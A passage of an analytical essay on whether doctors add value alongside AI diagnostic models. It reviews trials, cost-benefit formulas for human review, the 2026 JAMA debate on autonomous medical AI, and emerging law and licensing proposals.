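Everett and colleagues suspected that the disappointing result of the 2024 diagnosis trial came from the way doctors had used GPT-4. They used the same cases and marking scheme, but wrote instructions that made the model follow a fixed procedure:

1. The doctor and the model each analyse the case.
2. The model sets out where the two analyses agree and disagree, and criticises each diagnosis.
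3. The doctor can discuss the case with the model and then gives a final answer.

Twenty-seven doctors saw the model's analysis before writing their own, and 43 wrote their own first. Both groups scored higher than the 75% that doctors scored with ordinary references, and neither group's score was significantly different, statistically, from the model's alone. The model alone averaged 87%, with a median of 89.5%.

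Neither version of the procedure produced two fully independent opinions, as intended. Doctors in the first group had read the model's answer before giving their own. In the second group, the model was given the doctor's answer first, which seems to have influenced its own. Everett and colleagues checked a random sample of 58 cases and found that all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the model's list 48% of the time when the doctor had answered first, but only 3% of the time when the model had. This repetition makes the model a poor check on the doctor's ideas. Running the model's analysis in a separate conversation would avoid the problem, much as Zöller and colleagues did by pooling answers from doctors and models that had not seen each other's.

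The trial also can't show exactly how much the model helped the doctors who answered first. They scored 75% at first and 82% after revising their answers with the model, but some would have improved on a second look without help. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that matter most for treatment, rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the 2024 trial to their procedure, because GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both trials. But 39% of the doctors in their trial used generative AI at least weekly, while 16% of those in the 2024 trial used a language model that often, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

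### Newer models and doctors working separately

Several studies published since then compare doctors with models but don't test the two together. They can show whether doctors or models judge better alone under the test conditions, which often restrict the doctors.

Brodeur and colleagues tested o1, a later version of o1-preview, on 76 real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The model and two senior hospital doctors each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's stay. The table shows how often their lists contained the correct diagnosis or one very close to it.

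| Point in the patient's stay | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrival, after a nurse's assessment | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

When patients arrived, o1 was right about nine more of them than the better of the two doctors. By the time they were admitted, its lead was two patients, which could easily be chance. The graders usually said they couldn't tell whether a list came from a doctor or a model, so a preference for either is unlikely to have affected the scores.

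An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), describes the conditions in more detail. The two doctors worked only from text in the patient's record, and could not see, question or examine anyone. They specialised in internal medicine, not emergency medicine. The nurse's entry already included a presumptive diagnosis, and the later notes included the treating doctors' examination and reasoning. The experiment therefore compares how the two doctors and the model interpreted facts that hospital staff had already collected.

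An exact diagnosis is also only part of emergency care. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency decisions are often about how urgent the problem is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately. Another of their experiments counted how many of the diagnoses too dangerous to miss appeared on each list, and o1-preview did not do significantly better than the doctors.

### Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator

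The widest gap between doctors and a model comes from a test in which the diagnostician has to ask for the facts. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 of the *New England Journal of Medicine* cases into exercises that begin with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or model then asks questions and orders tests, and a separate language model with access to the full case reveals only what they ask for.

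Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator instructs one language model to play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one tracks the cost, and one checks the work for consistency. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered an expensive brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong, at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

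| | Correct diagnosis | Average cost per case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with the panel, on a budget | 79.9% | About $2,400 |
| o3 with several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors attempted only the 56 most recent cases, though the models did at least as well on those as on the full set. Most of the orchestrator's accuracy came from o3 itself. The panel mainly helped by reaching a similar accuracy for less than a third of the cost.

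The doctors worked under unusual restrictions. All 21 were generalists, who in practice would refer many of these patients to a specialist. They also could not use search engines, language models or other online sources, because the published solutions were on the internet. As a rough guide to the effect of this ban, McDuff and colleagues found that on cases from the same series, search raised the share of cases in which doctors put the correct diagnosis first from 15.9% to 24.3%. A similar improvement would leave Nori and colleagues' doctors below 30%, still far behind o3. Specialists, who were not tested, might have closed much more of the gap.

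People who repeat comparisons like these can leave out the conditions of the test. An article in Medical Economics reports that o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 doctors on 302 of them. The doctors' figure matches the one McDuff and colleagues recorded before their 20 doctors had looked anything up. The 24.3% those doctors achieved with search is the fairer comparison.

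None of the patients in Nori and colleagues' test was healthy or had a trivial complaint, so the test couldn't measure how often the orchestrator would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone who only has a cold. In a general practice, where most patients have common problems, such false alarms could do a lot of harm.

Two papers in *Nature* in June 2026 extended the comparison to disease management. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared a newer version of AMIE with primary-care doctors in simulated consultations, with actors playing the patients over several visits. Ferber and colleagues tested a separate system, MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action). According to Nature Asia's *人工知能:患者管理のための医療用AIモデル* (2026), both systems performed at least as well as doctors. The doctors in the AMIE study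 had to consult by typing, which suits a language model better than someone used to seeing and examining patients.

### Who gathers the facts

A model that diagnoses well from good notes may do badly without them. In 2026, Bean and colleagues published an experiment in which about 1,300 British adults without medical training read descriptions of ten medical situations. They had to say what might be wrong and whether to seek care. Some could ask one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home.

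When given the full case descriptions, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using those models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people without them. Users often left out important facts, and sometimes didn't pick out the right condition when the model mentioned it. On this evidence, a hospital can't use a model's performance on written cases to predict how well it will help patients.

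The lay participants were passing on symptoms they had read about, not their own. A real patient knows much more about their own pain than a short description contains, so it is fair to object that the result doesn't measure what a model could do by interviewing patients itself. The models were also old, and a current one might ask better questions. But the problem remains with real patients, because they have no medical training either and may not know which of their symptoms matter.

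Nori and colleagues' test avoids this difficulty. Their simulated patient answers every clear question accurately and in clinical language. The patient who had drunk hand sanitiser admitted it as soon as the panel asked, while a real patient might have denied it or been too confused to answer. The AMIE consultations were more realistic because they used actors, though the actors also followed a script.

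Brodeur and colleagues emphasise that doctors routinely use sights and sounds, such as signs of a patient's distress, that their text-only comparison left out. A doctor can also ask again when an answer doesn't make sense. Like other private information, this is a reason to have a skilled person with the patient, but not necessarily to leave the final decision to a doctor.

### When the model's advice is wrong

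Most of these trials measured the effect of whatever advice the model gave, which was usually good. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in some of the advice. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI, six written cases and advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

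The average understates the drop in scores on the cases with bad advice. If the errors didn't affect the other three cases, the doctors given erroneous advice would have scored 84.9% on those and about 61.7% on the cases with errors, for an average of 73.3%. Their scores would have fallen by about 23 points on the cases with errors, even though their training should have prepared them to check the advice. The experiment had no group without a model, so it can't show how much of the fall came from losing good advice and how much from receiving bad advice.

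A rough calculation shows how a tool can do this and still raise the average. Suppose that correct advice raises a doctor's score by 10 points, about the gain when GPT-4 answered first in Everett and colleagues' trial. If wrong advice leaves the doctor 23 points below that, it costs 13 points compared with no advice. With a share $w$ of the advice wrong, the average gain is

$$10(1-w) - 13w = 10 - 23w$$

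which is positive as long as $w$ is below about 43%. Even a mediocre model would pass this test. The figures come from different trials with different doctors, so the threshold is only illustrative, but it shows that a higher average score is poor evidence that doctors are catching the model's mistakes.

After seeing the model's suggestions, Shi and colleagues' crowdworkers also did much worse on questions the model got wrong. Doctors know far more about medicine than crowdworkers know about most test questions, but Qazi and colleagues' result suggests that expertise doesn't fully protect them.

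### Care of real patients

Better answers on written cases help patients only if they lead to better care. Studies in working clinics come closer to measuring this, but most still rely on experts' opinions of the decisions.

Zeltzer and colleagues (2025) examined 461 virtual visits to an American urgent-care service. An AI system questioned each patient by text and suggested a diagnosis and treatment before a doctor saw the patient by video. Expert doctors later rated the AI's suggestions optimal in about 77% of visits and the treating doctors' final decisions optimal in about 67%. The treating doctors could look at the suggestions, but it isn't clear how often they did, so the study can't distinguish doctors who rejected good advice from those who never read it. It also covered a limited range of common complaints and did not measure whether patients recovered sooner.

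Google has tried AMIE with real patients too. In a small study at a Boston clinic, patients described their problem to AMIE by text before an appointment with their own doctor, while a clinician watched for anything unsafe. Raters judged AMIE's diagnoses about as good as the doctors', but found the doctors' plans more practical and better value for money. This fits the idea that doctors have information about their patients and clinic that a model lacks. But all the patients used AMIE, so the study can't show whether it improved their care.

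Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, ran a larger study with OpenAI. Clinicians made the first decision, and the model checked their notes during the visit, interrupting only when it found a likely problem. The study covered about 40,000 visits in 2025. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients in the two groups reported similar recoveries.

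A randomised trial in Kenyan primary care, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, found that help from a language model improved clinicians' documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure.

One explanation is that the model improved the notes more than the decisions. Reviewers who work from records can only judge what the clinician wrote. A tool that prompts a clinician to record the reason for a prescription will improve the record even if the treatment stays the same. Better notes may still be useful, for instance to the next clinician who sees the patient, but they don't necessarily mean a better outcome.

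Another explanation is that most people who visit a primary-care clinic recover anyway, so even a real benefit is hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual standard of statistical significance, a trial needs roughly

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

patients in each group. Suppose, with invented figures, that 4% of patients have a treatment failure and better decisions would reduce this to 3.6%. The trial would then need about 36,000 patients in each group, and more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. A reduction of that size would matter to a country with millions of clinic visits a year. The Kenyan result is therefore a reason to doubt that the model had a large effect on patients, but it doesn't show that the effect was zero.

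### What the trials show about complementarity

The trials on written cases give good evidence of augmentation but no evidence of complementarity. Doctors did clearly better with a model in three of the four trials in the first table, but they did not beat the model alone in any of them. The comparisons with the model alone were imprecise, so doctors using a model may still have a small advantage in the management trial and in Everett and colleagues' trial. An advantage is much less likely in the 2024 diagnosis trial, where doctors with GPT-4 scored 16 points lower than GPT-4 alone.

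The doctors may still have had something to add. Zöller and colleagues found that pooling a doctor's diagnoses with a model's did better than the model alone, even for written cases. The weak point was the fourth premise, that there is a workable way to combine the answers so that the right one usually prevails. Giving doctors access to a model was not enough to achieve this. Everett and colleagues' procedure worked better, but mostly by bringing doctors up to the model's level.

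Written cases also leave out most of the information that only a doctor in the room with the patient would have. Studies that use them can't show whether a model would still outperform a doctor who had examined the patient, or whether it would need the doctor's findings to do so.

No study has yet tested complementarity on the outcomes of real patients. The Kenyan studies compared clinicians who had a model with clinicians who didn't, which can show augmentation at most. Clinicians with the model kept better records and made decisions that reviewers rated more highly, but the studies found no improvement in patients' recovery. A proper test would need a third group of patients for whom the model made the decisions. Someone would still have to examine these patients, record the findings and carry out the treatment, so the groups would differ only in who made the decisions.

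## Whether high stakes call for a human decision

Many people would let a model renew a repeat prescription but would want a doctor to decide whether a patient with chest pain can go home. The worse a mistake would be, the more it seems to matter that a person makes or at least approves the decision. Higher stakes justify more effort to avoid mistakes, but a human reviewer causes some mistakes as well as preventing others, and both kinds become more serious as the stakes rise.

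### What a review is worth

Suppose a model makes a decision, and a person then reviews it and can overturn it. The average value of the review per case is

$$V = e\,k\,L_1 - (1-e)\,w\,L_2 - c$$

Here $e$ is the model's error rate, $k$ is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and $w$ is the share of its correct answers that the reviewer overturns. $L_1$ is the loss from an uncorrected error, $L_2$ is the loss from overturning a correct answer, and $c$ is the cost of the review.

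Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time, and a reviewer catches 30% of its errors but overturns 2% of its correct answers. Over 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 15 of the 50 errors and wrongly reverses 19 of the 950 correct answers. If a missed error and a wrong reversal cost the same, the review does more harm than good even if it is free. If a missed error costs three times as much, the review is worthwhile if it is cheap enough. The table shows the value per case when a review costs $50. All these figures are invented.

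| Loss from a wrong reversal | Missed error costs the same | Missed error costs three times as much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | −$54 | −$24 |
| $10,000 | −$90 | +$210 |
| $100,000 | −$450 | +$2,550 |

Raising the stakes makes the $50 matter less. It does not turn a harmful review into a useful one, and in the middle column it makes the harm worse. Leaving the cost aside, a review helps only if

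$$\frac{k}{w} > \frac{1-e}{e}\cdot\frac{L_2}{L_1}$$

Suppose overturning a right answer does as much harm as leaving a wrong one in place. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, review reduces the expected harm only when the reviewer is more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. At a 1% error rate, the reviewer has to be more than 99 times as likely.

The common view that high stakes call for a human decision is more plausible when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other, as often happens in medicine. Sending home someone who is having a heart attack can kill them, while keeping a healthy person overnight wastes a bed. A hospital could therefore let doctors admit patients whom the model would send home, but not the reverse, so that a doctor's wrong reversals would do little harm. It could also get some of this caution without a reviewer, by telling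 the model to admit anyone with more than a small risk. The doctor would then have to contribute more than caution, for example by noticing which patients look ill. In other grave decisions, mistakes in either direction can be disastrous. If a patient may need a dangerous brain operation, operating and not operating can both be fatal mistakes.

The catch rate $k$ also depends on what the model shows the reviewer. In *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?*, Bihorac (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, in which 457 American clinicians assessed patients with sudden breathing failure. When the clinicians saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI system, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the system had used did little to help. A hospital can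 measure $k$ and $w$ for its own staff by slipping cases with known answers into their work, and it would learn more from this than from considering how serious the decisions are.

### The case for AI alone

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, argues that doctors who correct AI's work will soon make care worse. Its writers are the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser; his research colleague Abe Baker-Butler; the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI; and Khosla's son Neal. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online clinic in which his father has also invested. According to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, he has described its mission as proving that AI could outperform people at the core cognitive work of medicine. Because the Khoslas stand to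 gain if the essay persuades people, its evidence should be checked carefully.

The essay claims that models already match or beat doctors at five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. It also claims that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it is also better than doctors and AI together. The writers expect AI to be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

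Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites a 2023 randomised trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin with the help of a voice-based AI system. They reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose doctors adjusted it in the usual way. The difference probably comes more from frequent contact than from better judgement, since patients using the system at home can change a dose without waiting for an appointment.

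The essay bases its claim about teams on Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis and on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that doctors with AI did no better than AI alone. The essay gives two reasons: experts tend to distrust advice from algorithms even when they know it is more accurate than their own judgement, and doctors may lose skills that they leave to AI.

Emanuel told Southwick that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who overrules it is more likely to be making an error than finding one. The review formula mostly supports this. With an error rate of 0.1%, equal losses and a reviewer who catches 30% of errors, review does more harm than good if the reviewer overturns more than about three in 10,000 correct answers, a limit few people would stay within. However, no published trial shows a model that is right 99.9% of the time on real patients, and at the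 error rates in the trials a reviewer has more errors to find.

The claim about teams is also too general. In most of the experiments in the meta-analysis, a person saw the AI system's answer and then decided. Zöller and colleagues found that pooling separate diagnoses from a doctor and a model gave better results than the model alone, even when the model was more accurate than the average doctor. There is therefore fairly good evidence against having doctors approve or change a model's answers, but much weaker evidence against using their opinions in other ways.

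Medical Economics also lists caveats that the essay's writers accept. Most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. A few recent studies found that doctors matched or outperformed AI, for instance in diagnosing an intermittent heart rhythm disorder and in cases with unusual features. Models can behave unpredictably when testers try to make them fail. Much of medicine also depends on physical procedures, such as surgery and delivering babies, that robots can't yet perform alone.

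### The doctors' replies

The American Medical Association, which represents doctors and so has a stake in the matter, rejected the essay. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency department, as Owens (2026) reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. He also said that performing a diagnostic test is not practising medicine. Neither remark addresses the essay's question, which is whether patients would fare better. His better objection, reported by WIRED, was that some of the studies the essay cites are simulations and some contradict its conclusions.

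That same week the AMA published a framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), which describes doctors' core responsibilities as lasting even as their tasks change. According to Southwick, these responsibilities include weighing competing risks and making decisions that reflect each patient's preferences and goals. This is partly a claim about who should decide how much each outcome matters, and a patient could do that by talking to a model.

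Robert Wachter, a doctor whose book *A Giant Leap* the essay criticises, concedes much more. He had predicted that AI-aided doctors would provide the best care and AI alone would be medicine's "economy class". But in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), he accepts that AI will often outperform doctors when someone has already collected the relevant facts, and that doctors may then get in the way. He also expects AI to eventually learn to make sense of messy real cases by itself.

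Wachter still disagrees about what else doctors do. He compares them to a hotel doorman. A hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door may find out too late that he also hailed taxis, recognised guests and kept out thieves. Patients may likewise value things about doctors that no test of diagnosis measures. Wachter also argues that a doctor has to draw out the facts, citing Bean and colleagues' experiment, in which people without medical training did much worse using the models than the models did alone.

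Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied to him in the same post. They point out that Bean and colleagues' participants were passing on somebody else's symptoms. A participant who read about the worst headache of someone's life might tell the model only about a "bad headache", a mistake a person with the headache would be unlikely to make. They also cite an earlier study in which expert doctors compared AMIE with primary-care doctors in typed consultations with actors. The table shows how often the experts rated each part of the interview favourably.

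| Part of the interview | AMIE | Doctors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The patient's main complaint | 97% | 50% |
| Symptoms elsewhere in the body | 88% | 35% |
| Past illnesses | 85% | 50% |
| Medicines | 68% | 45% |
| Family history | 50% | 21% |

This is good evidence that a model can ask the right questions, at least in writing and when the person answers clearly. Emanuel and Baker-Butler's other example, Zeltzer and colleagues' study of virtual visits, is weaker than they suggest. They stress that doctors made worse recommendations than the AI system despite having access to its advice, but nobody knows how often the doctors looked at it.

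They answer the doorman comparison by pointing out that doctors, unlike doormen, can kill people. They say doctors in the United States misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year and prescribe unsuitable drugs to 15% to 35% of older people living at home. They compare keeping doctors involved in decisions to letting people drive cars with automatic safety features, and say those cars still kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would.

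Because doctors' mistakes kill patients, whatever else doctors offer has to be very valuable to justify leaving decisions to them. But the figures cover only the mistakes doctors make now, and the case for a model depends on how many of those it would avoid and how many new ones it would add. Emanuel himself told Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often doctors get a diagnosis wrong. The comparison with cars has a similar gap, because researchers can count deaths on the road but nobody has yet measured what happens to patients whom AI treats alone.

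Sumant Ranji, a doctor who draws on decades of work on improving hospital care, mainly objects that most studies of AI in medicine measure processes rather than outcomes. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he explains that health services usually measure structures, such as staff and equipment; processes, such as whether a doctor ordered the recommended test; and outcomes, such as whether the patient recovered. Some processes are closely linked to better outcomes, but hospitals have adopted others as targets with little evidence that they help anyone. In the Kenyan trial, for example, the model improved the notes, which are part of the process, but not the rate of treatment failure, which is an outcome.

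Ranji is right that better answers may not make patients healthier, but that is also true when doctors use AI. The Kenyan trial tested clinicians who used a model, so if anything it is evidence against the arrangement the AMA prefers. Emanuel agrees that AI needs trials on real patients, and attributes the lack of them to unsettled rules about approval, liability and payment. Until someone runs those trials, neither side can show that its arrangement is better for patients.

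### Accountability, consent and trust

Patients might want a person to take responsibility for a model's mistakes, even if it made fewer than any doctor. Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, two doctors who worked on the 2024 diagnosis trial, argue that taking this responsibility is the clinician's lasting role. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their commentary. Guidelines rest on trials whose participants often differ from the patient being treated, so good doctors sometimes depart from them, and Parsons and Rodman think someone must be responsible for that decision.

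They add that clinicians who will have to answer for a result weigh the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". If this leads to better decisions, patients' outcomes should improve, so this part of the argument depends on accuracy after all. Having to answer for the result could also make decisions worse, as when a doctor who fears a lawsuit orders tests that the patient doesn't need.

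A harmed patient has a claim to an explanation and redress however accurate the model is, but this does not require a doctor to approve every decision. The head of a hospital laboratory takes responsibility for thousands of machine-analysed blood tests by choosing and checking the machines and investigating complaints. A doctor could take responsibility for a clinic's use of a model in the same way.

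The principle of consent is a reason to let patients choose whether a doctor or a model makes the decision. Someone who wants a doctor to decide should be able to refuse a model, even a more accurate one, just as patients can refuse an operation that would help them. For the same reason, a patient who prefers the model's decision can reasonably object to a rule requiring that a doctor be able to override it. Either choice means little unless the patient knows how often the doctor and the model tend to be wrong.

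Trust can affect health, since advice works only if the patient follows it. Suppose a model's treatment plans work for 90% of the patients who follow them and a doctor's for 85%. If 80% of patients follow the model's plan and 95% follow the doctor's, the model's plans help 72% of patients and the doctor's about 81%. A doctor who passes on the model's plan unchanged might do better than either. Emanuel acknowledges that people forgive a death caused by a person more readily than one caused by a machine. This reason for a human decision could weaken as patients get used to AI, or strengthen after a well-publicised death caused by AI.

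### Rare disasters and repeated errors

A model with a low error rate can still make a few terrible errors. Suppose a model makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases, of which 49 cause one unit of harm each and one causes 200. A reviewer catches only 10% of the ordinary mistakes but 80% of the terrible ones, and wrongly overturns 2% of correct answers, causing one unit of harm each time. On average the reviewer prevents about 165 units of harm and causes 19. An unweighted count of mistakes would miss this benefit, because the reviewer corrects only about 6 of the 50 mistakes and introduces 19 new ones.

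This works only if the worst mistakes are easy to spot. Some are, such as a dose ten times too high, though a simple program can catch that too. Others look reasonable. Bihorac describes one of the errors that Qazi and colleagues planted in their experiment. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and a blood test that pointed to myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease. The AI system suggested ALS, which is fatal, and cited a muscle test result that the doctors had never been given. Doctors who trust such an answer could withhold treatment from someone who needs it.

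Hospitals also need skilled doctors who can work without a model. Emanuel gives the examples of power cuts and cyberattacks. This is a reason to train and employ doctors, but not to have them approve a model's decisions when the model is available.

A single model can also repeat one error across a whole country. Suppose 10,000 patients have a certain condition, and each of their doctors independently has a 1% chance of treating it wrongly. About 100 patients will get the wrong treatment, almost certainly between 70 and 130. Now suppose one model treats them all, and has a 1% chance of a flaw that makes it treat this condition wrongly every time. The expected number is still 100, but the actual number will be either zero or 10,000. A health service could reasonably accept a slightly higher average number of errors to avoid the risk of 10,000 at once, because it might not be able to treat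 so many injured patients at the same time.

Repetition makes an error easier to find, however, if someone is looking for it. Suppose a flaw affects 5% of a model's decisions, and the reviewer is again someone who catches 30% of errors. Each case the reviewer checks then has a 1.5% chance of exposing the flaw. If the reviewer checks a random sample of $n$ cases, the chance of finding it at least once is

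$$1 - (1 - 0.015)^n$$

which is about 95% for 200 cases. The reviewer who did harm by approving each decision can therefore be very useful as an auditor. An auditor's false alarms lead to a second look, not to the wrong treatment, and the developer can fix the flaw for every patient at once. The calculation assumes that the reviewer's misses are independent. If the flaw is of a kind that fools most people, checking 200 cases may not reveal it, and the hospital would have to compare the model's decisions with what later happened to the patients.

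### Blame without control

A rule that a person must approve each decision can create only the appearance of accountability. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's examples, which include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, the nearest human operator absorbed much of the blame, which protected the reputation of the system and its designers.

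Doctors who supervise a model could end up in this position. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalls Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, asking whether it is fair that the doctor is the one who gets sued when a model goes wrong, if it was right the last 20 times and the doctor has learned to trust it. A careful doctor might check everything from scratch, but then the model saves no time, and a hospital that bought it to see more patients is unlikely to allow this.

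Payment rules may encourage the same arrangement. According to a summary of the *JAMA* essay by the medical reference service epocrates, insurers have no category for care without a clinician, and regulation and liability rules are also based on the assumption that a human supervises. A clinic that can charge only when a doctor signs has a reason to employ a doctor to sign, whether or not the signature improves care.

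The policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. In a 2022 paper, he concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies create a false sense of security that makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms. Green proposes that an agency justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works before relying on that oversight. The agency would therefore have to measure $k$ and $w$ in the review formula first.

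Parsons and Rodman partly anticipate this criticism. They say that a clinician owns a decision only if the clinician still reasons about it and has a stake in the result, conditions that a doctor approving a hundred decisions an hour can't meet. Their argument therefore supports making a doctor fully responsible for fewer decisions, or for the system as a whole, rather than nominal oversight.

### What the law requires

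The European Union's AI Act, the best-known law on this question, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The oversight must match the system's risk and autonomy. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote identification from faces or other biometric data, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

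The Act originally applied these rules from August 2026 to listed high-risk uses, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, and from August 2027 to AI in products such as medical devices. The EU has since moved to postpone these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Emphasising the ability to intervene makes sense, because a hospital could meet the requirement with audits and a way to stop the system. But Green's criticism applies to a hospital that offers its staff's power to overrule a model as proof that they are good at it.

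The United States has no comparable law. In August 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, issued a non-binding discussion paper on generative AI. According to Owens, the FDA considered assessing generative AI devices much as doctors are assessed. Doctors take exams and then practise under supervision, and a regulator that copied only the exams would test models only on what they already do best. The AMA has called for the FDA's oversight to depend on how risky each use is.

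Utah has gone further than the FDA. In a pilot that began in January 2026, the state lets an AI system from Doctronic renew certain prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor's approval. Doctors first had to review 250 renewals in each class of drug, which is enough to reveal common problems but could miss rare ones. Even if the reviewers found no harmful renewals and missed none, the true rate of harmful renewals could still be as high as about 1.2%. Renewals are a sensible place to start because a doctor has already chosen the drug, and because wrongly refusing one can also harm a patient who runs out of tablets. An AMA resolution also mentions a bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, on whether AI with FDA approval should be able to prescribe drugs.

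Two proposals from the autumn of 2026 would license clinical AI in different ways. The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, has written a model law for American states. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, but neither state passed one. The AMA published a rival framework in October. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) compares the two proposals.

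| | Cicero Institute's model law | AMA's framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who or what gets the licence | A company that provides care through AI, with no human supervision of each case if it chooses | An AI system, for one defined clinical function |
| Evidence | A provisional licence for two years, then performance at least as good as a reasonably prudent human provider's | Evidence before the system gets any authority, and continued good performance to keep it |
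| Who answers for mistakes | The company, whose medical director is not automatically liable for what the AI does | Developers for the design, health systems for how they use it, and doctors for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise |

The AMA's division of responsibility addresses Elish's concern directly by tying each party's liability to its authority, its access to information and its ability to prevent harm. A doctor who had no realistic chance of catching an error would not bear the blame for it. The framework also goes further than some of the AMA's other positions. The AMA's delegates have voted that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker, and the AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* rules out licensing it as a doctor. A footnote in the October framework reconciles it with these positions by defining its licence as permission to perform a function,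 not to practise medicine.

The Cicero Institute's performance standard is reasonable in principle, because it compares the AI system with the care patients would otherwise get. The procedure is much weaker. If a state didn't decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically receive its provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. The state would also need approval from two-thirds of an advisory board appointed by the governor to adopt any rule that materially restricts what AI providers may do. Patients could therefore be relying on an AI system for up to two years before anyone outside the company had shown that it was as good as a doctor.

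## Whether complementarity lasts as models improve

The last of the five premises is that people will still have something to add as models improve. When a team chooses between a person's answer and a model's, the person can help only in cases the model gets wrong, so the possible gain in accuracy can't exceed the model's error rate. A person could add at most 15 percentage points if the model is wrong in 15% of cases, and at most two if it is wrong in 2%.

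Realistic gains shrink much faster than this limit. The sensitivity formula from the section on different errors gives the accuracy of the best combination of two judges' impressions. The table covers 100,000 hypothetical cases in which the person's sensitivity is 1, which makes them right 69% of the time alone, and the noise correlation is 0.2.

| Model's sensitivity | Model's accuracy alone | Model's mistakes | Mistakes the best combination removes |
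| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 84.1% | 15,866 | About 1,080 |
| 3 | 93.3% | 6,681 | About 180 |
| 4 | 97.7% | 2,275 | About 14 |
| 5 | 99.4% | 621 | 0 |

As the model's sensitivity rises from 2 to 4, the gain falls from about one percentage point to just over 0.01. With a sensitivity of 4, the model makes 2,275 mistakes. The person alone would get about half of those cases right, but their impression is too weak to show reliably which ones. If each case took five minutes to review, the person would work for about 600 hours to remove one mistake.

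Three changes could reopen the gap. The next table shows each change applied separately to a model with a sensitivity of 4.

| Change | Mistakes removed in 100,000 cases |
| --- | --- |
| None | About 14 |
| The two judges' noise becomes unrelated | About 310 |
| New private information doubles the person's sensitivity | About 450 |
| Cases become harder for the model only, halving its sensitivity | About 1,080 |
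| Cases become harder for both, halving both sensitivities | About 30 |

Harder work preserves complementarity only if it is harder for the model than for the person. Having experts concentrate on difficult cases while models take over routine ones, as people often suggest, helps accuracy only if the experts are still good at the cases the model gets wrong.

### Chess

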